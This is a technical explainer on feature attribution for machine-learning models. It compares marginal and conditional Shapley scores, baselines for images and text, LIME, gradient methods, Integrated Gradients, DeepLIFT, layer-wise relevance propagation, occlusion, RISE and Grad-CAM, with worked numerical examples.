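Frye and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from a similar case. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the column for sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet its average marginal score for sex was zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores. A company could hide a dependence on sex this way from an auditor who looks only at marginal scores.

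These cases are compatible because they concern different facts about a model. A marginal score of zero is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the column for sex, but it is misleading if the question is whether the predictions still follow sex through other columns, such as marital role. A conditional score can expose such a proxy, but it cannot show whether the model uses the sex column itself. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* points out that a plain analysis of correlations, without SHAP, can also find proxies.

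### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal scores depend on predictions for rows that mix values from different people. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a mixed row can describe a husband who has never married. Training does not constrain a model's output on such off-distribution rows, so a flexible model's behaviour on them may be unrelated to its behaviour on real rows.

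Frye and colleagues measured the damage in a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden number that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features were readings of the opposite number, which made those rows outliers. An outlier detector classified every row correctly. In a good explanation of an outlier, the five reversed features should have the five highest scores.

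A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test when there was almost no noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal explanations failed because of the mixed rows. Combining readings of 0 with readings of 1 creates an outlier even when all the original values came from normal rows, so the marginal calculation produced its own alarms and divided the credit for them among the features.

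The conditional calculation had an unusual advantage in this test because Frye and colleagues had generated the data and knew its exact distribution. One can also defend the marginal scores as a correct description of the model, which does raise an alarm for the mixed rows. That description matters to someone who expects faulty or malicious inputs, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why this particular row stands out from the real ones.

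### Estimating the conditional distribution

Real data rarely contain enough rows that match the input on several features. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which no other row shares any of the input's values, as can happen when values are as precise as an income recorded to the cent. The first feature considered then matches only the input's own row, so it gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this result, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count. In the diabetes data, tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different scores.

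The alternative is to estimate, for every coalition, how the missing features depend on the present ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extend KernelSHAP with several ways to do this. One assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution, so a formula gives the distribution of the missing values given the present ones. Another handles features that aren't normally distributed by transforming each one to a normal distribution, sampling the missing values, and converting them back.

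Their third method makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It weights each training row by its similarity to the input on the present features,

weight = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where D is the distance and σ is a setting that the analyst chooses. A small σ relies on a few close rows, which makes the estimate noisy. As σ grows, the weights even out and the method turns back into ordinary KernelSHAP with marginal scores. Aas and colleagues found that this method worked well with up to about three features present and that the normal-distribution methods did better with more, so they also combined the two.

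For inputs with many features, Frye and colleagues train a neural network either to generate plausible missing values or to predict the value function directly. In all of these approaches, errors in the estimated distribution cause errors in the scores. Marginal scores don't require this estimate, but they depend on the model's behaviour on mixed rows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) therefore concludes that both choices introduce serious problems.

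### Explaining the model or the data

Several experiments seem to favour marginal or conditional scores largely because of what they count as the true score. Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of score on linear models and took a feature's true score to be its weight times its distance from the mean. This is the marginal score of a linear model, so the marginal calculation was bound to do better. Aas and colleagues also used a linear model, with three normally distributed features, but took the exact conditional scores as the truth. Ordinary KernelSHAP was the least accurate method they tested once the correlation between the features exceeded 0.05.

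Marginal and conditional scores can differ for the same prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with normally distributed features with mean 0, and explains the input (1, 1, 1). The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, their conditional scores are 2.4 and 2.6, because each feature helps predict the other. With a perfect correlation, both would score 2.5.

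The same paper compares the two kinds of score on two practical tasks. In one, a model predicts whether borrowers will default. The researchers reset each applicant's features to their averages, one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal scores. This was also to be expected, because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). The result still matters to a refused applicant, because changing a feature that the model ignores won't help them.

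The other task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response from those 40. They fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because genes the model had dropped could still get credit. But the marginal scores improved when the researchers fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

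Frye and colleagues give another reason to associate conditional scores with the data. They predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding each answer agreed with its average conditional score in the model that used all ten. In the limit of a perfect model, conditional scores depend only on how well the features predict the outcome.

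Sometimes the analyst can avoid the choice by scoring correlated features as a group, as Aas and colleagues suggest. In the worked example, a single feature made of x₁ and x₂ would score 0.5 for both models under both value functions. The marginal and conditional scores of groups always agree if the groups are independent of one another. Grouping suits columns that record the same quantity twice, such as a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that duplicates should not change which factor looks important. However, a group's score does not show how much each member contributes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also argues that rankings of correlated features can still flip between retrained models even if the analyst changes the value function.

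### Images

An analyst can replace the missing part of a photograph with black, an average colour, a blurred copy or new content from a generative model. With each choice, the scores miss or understate the effect of some features. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline the pixels of a black cat score zero, however much the network relies on them. Blurring removes edges and texture but keeps broad areas of colour, so the scores understate the effect of colour.

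Infilling applies the conditional value function to images. It avoids leaving grey holes, but a generator given the rest of a beach may fill the missing sea back in. Removing only the sea then hardly changes the network's output, even if the network depends on the sea.

The model can also treat the filler as a cue. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some trained agents confused a blurred patch with their target, so the researchers replaced the blur with the corresponding part of an average frame. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) shows that changing the blur width can also visibly change the map.

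*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline using 500 photographs and one image classifier. It compared Integrated Gradients with two variants that take other paths from the baseline to the photograph. The table gives a quality score for the maps (higher is better), based on how the classifier's output changes when pixels are added or removed in order of attribution.

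| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For Integrated Gradients, replacing the zero image with a blurred copy nearly doubled the score. Each method did best with a different baseline, so none is best in general. With the average colour as the baseline, the guided variant did slightly better than the paper's proposed spectral variant. These scores measure the quality of the maps, not how far apart they are. Tests of this kind also have to fill in missing pixels.

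*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) compares maps made with different baselines using RISE, a method that covers random parts of a photograph and records the network's output. For one photograph and the same network, changing the baseline changed how many of the people in the picture the map highlighted, and the paper concludes that the map "can completely change".

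The choice of baseline matters less in some settings. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) scores whole concepts instead of pixels and sets the baseline for layer outputs inside the network rather than for the input image. Switching the baseline from zeros to average values made little difference, and using random noise mostly preserved the ranking of images by concept score.

A common rule is to choose a neutral baseline, one for which the network favours no class. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) warns that a baseline can satisfy this rule and still give a misleading map. It reviews several studies, including one on brain scans, in which the choice of baseline changed the attributions. Some of these studies found the zero baseline unreliable.

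### Text

To treat a word in a text as missing, the analyst can delete it or replace it with a placeholder called a mask. Deletion is harmless for a model that only counts words. For a model that uses word order, deletion moves the remaining words together and can create a phrase with a different meaning. A mask keeps the other words in position, but the masked text is off-distribution for a model trained without masks.

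Suppose a model rates how positive a review is, from 0 to 1, and gives "not bad" 0.7. With deletion, it gives "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. With masks, it gives 0.2 when only "bad" is visible, 0.3 when only "not" is visible and 0.5 when both words are masked. The Shapley formula gives these scores:

| Word | Score with deletion | Score with masks |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.25 | 0.15 |
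| bad | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Both pairs add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. But a display that colours words by sign would show "bad" as negative in one version and positive in the other. A language model could instead fill the gap with likely words. This would be a conditional value function for text and, as with other conditional value functions, users would have to trust the model that supplies the filler.

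### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey ask studies to name the value function and the baseline they used. Someone who reads a set of scores needs the following details to interpret them:

1. The value function, given as a definition or formula, since "SHAP" and "interventional" each have more than one meaning.
2. The baseline, or the background rows, including how many there are and which population they come from. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant may be better served by a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only features the applicant can change get a score.
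3. For conditional scores, the method of estimating the missing values and any setting such as σ.
4. For images and text, the exact filler, including its colour, the width of a blur or the placeholder.
5. The output that the scores explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that scores for a model's probability, its log odds and its yes-or-no decision can disagree about a feature's sign and about which feature matters most.
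6. Any strongly correlated features, and the scores under at least one other reasonable filler. If a feature leads the ranking under only one of them, the report should present that result as specific to the filler.

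## Computing scores with LIME and with gradients

LIME, like KernelSHAP, switches features off, fills in replacement values and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. It uses only the original model's predictions, so it works with any model. Gradient methods use the derivative, or slope, of the output with respect to each feature. In a neural network, one backward pass computes these derivatives for all features, so gradient methods are much faster than LIME when the input has many features. They don't work for decision trees, whose output changes in steps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

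### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues explain a prediction in four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME draws a random number of features to keep, then draws the features themselves. It deletes the other words of a text or greys out the other patches of a photograph.
2. Query the model on each altered input and record the output.
3. Weight each altered input z by its closeness to the original x, using exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance, and the analyst chooses σ, the kernel width.
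4. Fit a linear model with at most K features. LIME selects the K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares. These coefficients are the scores.

In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered inputs. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly set K, the number of features in the explanation, to 10. Every other feature scores zero, even if it has some effect.

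If the model is strongly curved even close to the input, even the best linear model may describe it poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered inputs and showing the result with the explanation. This check matters more for LIME than for KernelSHAP, whose coefficients can be exact Shapley values even when the fit is poor.

### Kernel width and sample count

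The earlier sickness model shows how much the kernel width can matter. Its output is 2 for both symptoms, 5 for only one and 0 for neither. Suppose LIME explains the output for the patient with both symptoms, queries all four combinations equally often, keeps both features and uses the number of removed symptoms as D². The two symptoms then get equal scores, which depend on σ as follows.

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one symptom removed | Weight with both removed | Score of each symptom |
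|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME compares the patient mainly with patients who have one symptom fewer. Removing either symptom raises the output from 2 to 5, so the scores approach −3. A wide kernel gives almost as much weight to the patient with no symptoms, and the scores approach 1. The sign changes at a kernel width of about 1.4. Each sign is correct for some question about the model, but someone who sees only the scores can't tell which question that is.

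The example also shows that LIME's scores lack completeness. At a width of 1 they add up to −1.7, but the output for this patient is 2 higher than for a patient with neither symptom.

In practice LIME queries the model on a random sample of combinations, so two runs can give different scores. If the sample contains no patient with only a cough, a linear model can fit the other three combinations exactly, whatever the kernel width. Fever then scores 5 and cough −3, although their roles in the model are identical. Ten random draws miss that combination about 6% of the time. A text of 50 words has about a quadrillion combinations, so any sample misses nearly all of them.

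Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples reduces the variation between runs but does not change the effect of the kernel width.

### How KernelSHAP differs from LIME

KernelSHAP, in the form for which Lundberg and Lee proved that it returns Shapley values, differs from LIME in three ways:

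- KernelSHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, while LIME's weight keeps falling as the altered input moves away from the original.
- KernelSHAP has to match the outputs for the empty and full coalitions exactly. LIME has no such requirement, which is why its scores lack completeness.
- KernelSHAP can give every feature a score, while LIME limits the number of features to K.

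In the sickness example, KernelSHAP gives each symptom a score of 1, the same as LIME with a very wide kernel. With more features, the two methods' scores can differ. For a rule that outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, LIME gives each condition a score of 1/4 if it weights all eight combinations equally, while each condition's Shapley value is 1/3.

### The plain gradient

The plain gradient method scores feature i by the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ, the change in the output F per unit of a very small change in that feature. It needs no baseline and only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

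The best-known failure of gradient scores is saturation, the flat-output problem described earlier. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0 although the output is 1.

Gradient maps for photographs also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) traced one cause by making changes to a photograph of a gazelle that were too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed sharply across these versions. A slope at one exact point may therefore reflect a meaningless local fluctuation. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the noise could also accurately reflect how the network works, if its decision really does depend on scattered pixels.

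### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

aᵢ = average of ∂F(x + noise)/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies.

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with a noise level (standard deviation) of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They compared the maps by eye, so their result is evidence of plausibility but doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

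Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. If a pixel is already at maximum brightness, about half of its noisy copies will be above that maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these out-of-range copies cause up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. Suppose the function is min(x, 1), x ranges from 0 to 2, and the noise level is 20% of that range, or 0.4. At x = 2, only 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.006.

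### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope, which measures sensitivity, by the feature's value gives a score closer to the feature's contribution. In a linear model, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to the output. The method uses a baseline of zero, so if black has the value 0, it misses black objects, as do other methods with a black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that sharp edges in the resulting saliency maps may come from the photograph, because multiplying by the pixel values copies its edges into the map.

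Gradient times input is still zero in the saturated example, since 2 × 0 = 0. It can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a unit that outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and 0 otherwise. At x = 9.99, the score is 0. At x = 10.01, the slope is 1 and the score is 10.01, although the output has only risen to 0.01.

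### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids both problems by averaging the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′)] dt.

The model receives the baseline at t = 0, the input at t = 1, and a blend of the two in between. With a black baseline, the blends are darkened copies of the photograph.

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope of min(x, 1) is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. For the unit with a threshold at 10, the score at an input of 10.01 is 0.01, which also equals the rise in the output.

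Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. In the saturated example, five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 give a score of 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. The exact scores add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, so if the approximate scores don't, the analyst needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

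Completeness also lets an analyst add up scores by group. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction, and unbonded pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to find a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining the information about atoms and pairs.

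A curved path from the baseline to the input would also give complete scores. Any such path gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, and if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable features alike, and claimed that no other single path always does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each with a different set of conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets within a class of methods.

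### Two complete methods, two answers

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the quiz money differently, as they did in the example with the smaller of two numbers. The payout is the maximum of 5, 4 and 0, and the baseline is 0 for each man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Integrated Gradients raises the three numbers together from the baseline, to 5t, 4t and 0 at point t. The first number is the largest throughout, so the payout has a slope of zero with respect to the other two, and the scores are 5, 0 and 0.

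Both sets of scores add up to 5. The Shapley values give the second man credit because the group would still win $4 if the first man were absent. The Integrated Gradients calculation doesn't include that case.

This is consistent with Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only Shapley values have the properties they wanted, because the theorem concerns a game in which each feature is either on or off. In the example of the three men, only eight payouts matter, one for each combination of men present or absent. Integrated Gradients follows a continuous path, so its scores depend on how the model behaves between those eight points.

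Two small models show the difference. One computes x₁x₂ and the other computes x₁x₂². For both, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Model | Output with both features on | Output otherwise | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁x₂² | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The two models are identical as on-off games, so consistency requires them to have the same scores. Under Integrated Gradients, the score of x₁ drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although x₁ adds the same amount to any given coalition in both models. Integrated Gradients therefore violates consistency, one of the properties in the theorem, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

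Each joining order in the Shapley value is also a path, which moves one feature at a time from its baseline value to its real value. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all these paths. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, following a single path takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Integrated Gradients needs at most a few hundred.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces slopes with the multipliers that Deep SHAP later used, and combines them in the same kind of backward pass. It has its own rules for dividing a unit's change among the unit's inputs.

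For a weighted sum, the Linear rule credits each input with its weight times its difference from the baseline. For a unit that transforms a single number x into y, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in y divided by the change in x. In the saturated example, the output changes by 1 while the input changes by 2, so the multiplier is 1/2 and the score is 1, as with Integrated Gradients.

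The Rescale rule can give a score of zero to a feature that matters. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). With an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1. The Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The RevealCancel rule handles the positive and negative parts of a unit's input separately. The unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) receives +3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Adding +3 first raises the unit's output by 3, and adding it second raises it by 2, for an average of 2.5. Adding −1 first changes the output by 0, and adding it second changes it by −1, for an average of −0.5. Since the network subtracts this unit from x₁, the scores become 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which are also the Shapley values.

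Shrikumar and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network. They trained it on artificial DNA sequences to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns a total score of zero or less, although the task required both. Using RevealCancel in the layer that combines the patterns fixed this, but using it in every layer added noise.

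They also recommend explaining a classifier's raw score instead of its probability. Suppose the raw score is x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a baseline probability of 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) the rise is still 0.5, so x₁ gets only 0.25, even though its value has doubled. Other complete methods that split the credit equally at (100, 100) give the same result.

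### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the network's output and divide it among the units of each earlier layer until they reach the pixels. They call the amount that a unit receives its relevance. In the basic rule, unit k passes its relevance Rₖ back to unit i in proportion to what i contributed:

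relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × uᵢwᵢₖ / Σ uₕwₕₖ,

where uᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum covers all units h that feed into k. Every layer has the same total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output itself. Completeness, by contrast, concerns the difference from the baseline's output.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.99, their sum is 0.01, and the rule passes back 300 and −299. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount ε. With ε = 1, the unit passes back 2.97 and −2.96. These values are smaller in magnitude, but they add up to 0.01, so almost all of the relevance is lost.

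Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation by constraints that many rules can satisfy, and practitioners often combine several rules in one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, applied the ε rule with ε = 1 to the classification layers and the αβ rule to the layers that detect visual patterns. Readers therefore need to know which rules a study used, not just the name of the method, to understand how its scores were computed.

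Some rules give results equivalent to an older method, gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rules, without such safeguards, match it up to a scaling factor. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for the ε rule in networks whose units add no constants and output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation share a weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two networks:

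- f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks have the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the constant 1 enters at a different step. Layer-wise relevance propagation also gives different scores for the two networks. Whether these differences are a defect depends on whether an explanation should be faithful to a network's input-output behaviour or to its internal computation.

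### Choosing a method

An analyst who can only send inputs to a model and read its predictions is limited to methods such as KernelSHAP and LIME. For an analyst with access to the network, the choice depends on whether the question is only about the model's behaviour near the input or also about its behaviour farther away. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) separates methods that approximate the model near the input, such as the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which also depend on the model's behaviour around a baseline that may be far from the input. LIME belongs to the first group only if its kernel is narrow, as the sickness example shows.

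In the table, one call to a gradient method means a forward and a backward run of the network.

| Method | Access needed | Model calls per explanation | Baseline needed | Completeness | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Predictions | One per sampled coalition and background row, often thousands | Yes | Yes | Off-distribution inputs; noisy scores with few samples |
| LIME | Predictions | 5,000 to 15,000 in the original paper | Filler for missing features | No | Scores change with kernel width and between runs |
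| Gradient | Derivatives | 1 | No | No | Zero for saturated features; noisy maps |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives | 1 | Zero, implicitly | Only for some models, such as linear ones | Zero for black pixels and saturated features; jumps at thresholds |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives | About 50 | No | No | Saturation remains; noisy copies leave the valid range |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | 20 to 300, sometimes 1,000 | Yes | Yes, apart from the error of the finite sum | Misses features that matter only when another is absent; depends on the baseline |
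| DeepLIFT | All layers | 1, plus a forward run on the baseline | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule and on how the network is built |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All layers | 1 | Zero, implicitly | Scores add up to the output itself, less what the ε rule absorbs | Depends on the rules and on how the network is built |

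## Drawing a saliency map for an image classifier

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. To make a saliency map, an analyst chooses which output to explain, decides whether to score pixels or regions, computes the scores, combines the colour channels and draws the result. Each choice can change what the map seems to show.

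### Choosing the class score

A classifier scores every class, so a separate map can be drawn for each one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The maps show that the network recognized only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few black sheep, but a map cannot confirm that.

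Most networks compute a raw score for each class and then convert the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One class's probability therefore rises when another class's raw score falls. If a network with only two classes gives "cat" a raw score of 2 and "dog" a raw score of 1, the probability of "cat" is 73%. If a change to some pixels lowers the dog score to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 88%, although the cat score hasn't changed. A map of the probability would highlight those pixels as evidence for a cat. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, and used them for their saliency maps too. To explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", the analyst can map the difference between the two raw scores.

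### Why SHAP and LIME use superpixels

Analysts using KernelSHAP or LIME score patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, because a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ combinations of pixels switched on and off, and switching off one pixel rarely changes the output much. LIME forms superpixels with the Quick-Shift algorithm by default, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with its default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score.

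With 50 superpixels, the average patch in a 224-pixel photograph has about 1,000 pixels. If the network relies on a 100-pixel label inside a patch of grass, the map colours the whole patch, and nobody can tell whether the label or the grass mattered. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that LIME fits its regression to the on-off switches, not to the image, so it cannot detect differences within a patch.

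A misplaced boundary might split a wheel in two when the network can recognize a car from either half. Greying out one half at a time then doesn't change the network's output, so a LIME map with a narrow kernel gives both halves a score near zero.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic superpixels work badly when an object is partly covered or the picture is noisy, and lets users draw the patches by hand. This can fix a bad boundary, but it also builds the user's expectations into the map. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) shows two LIME maps for the same barley grain and network that differ only because the segmentation differs. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compared five scoring methods, including LIME, SHAP and RISE, and found that map quality depended much more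 on the choice of segmentation than on the choice among these methods.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion is the simplest way to make a map without access to the network's internals:

1. Cover one square of the photograph with grey.
2. Run the classifier and record how much the class score falls.
3. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole photograph.
4. Draw the fall at each position as a heat map.

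With a square 64 pixels wide and a step of 8 pixels, a 224-pixel photograph needs 21 × 21 = 441 runs.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to check whether a network recognized objects or only their surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in one of the network's later layers was to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it.

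Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice, such as two dogs in one photograph, because it covers only one place at a time. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the photograph's size and crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask with values from 0 to 1.
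3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which blackens the pixels where the mask is 0.
4. Run the network and record the probability of the class.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and combine the masks.

For N masks, the score of pixel i is

aᵢ = Σ [probability with mask M × Mᵢ] / (N × average mask value).

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking individual pixels because small scattered changes can sharply alter a network's output and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

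*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if the masks contained only zeros and ones, a pixel's score would be the average output over all the masks that leave it visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 if a dog's head is visible and 0.1 if it is hidden, and half of the masks hide it. The head scores 0.9, and a patch of background scores 0.5 because half of the masks that leave the patch visible also show the head. Only the difference between the two scores is informative, and a colour scale that starts at zero would make the background look moderately important.

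On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, RISE did better than occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM in tests that remove or restore the highest-scoring pixels first. LIME had only 1,000 samples, which put it at a disadvantage to RISE. Some of the RISE maps that Petsiuk and colleagues show have noise in the background, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

### Grad-CAM

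A convolutional network moves small pattern detectors across a photograph. Each detector produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly its pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. The patterns in this layer are complex enough to represent parts of objects, and the maps still show where in the picture they appear.

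For each activation map Aₖ, Grad-CAM calculates the slope of the raw class score y with respect to every cell and averages these slopes into one weight. It then adds up the weighted activation maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

wₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all cells

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …).

Suppose the class is "tiger cat" and the layer has two 2-by-2 activation maps. One detects stripes and has a weight of 2. The other detects a dog's muzzle and has a weight of −1.

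| Cell | Stripes | Muzzle | 2 × stripes − muzzle | After the cut at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The two bottom cells contain evidence against "tiger cat", but the finished map shows them the same way as cells with no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they want to display only evidence for the class. When they skipped this step, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. An analyst who wants to see the evidence against a class can draw the negative totals in a second colour.

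The map is also coarse. In VGG, a widely used network, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph. A label 8 pixels high takes up half the height of a cell. Software usually enlarges the grid by blending neighbouring cells, which gives the highlighted area a smooth outline that isn't in the original grid. Each cell also responds to a much larger part of the photograph than the square beneath it.

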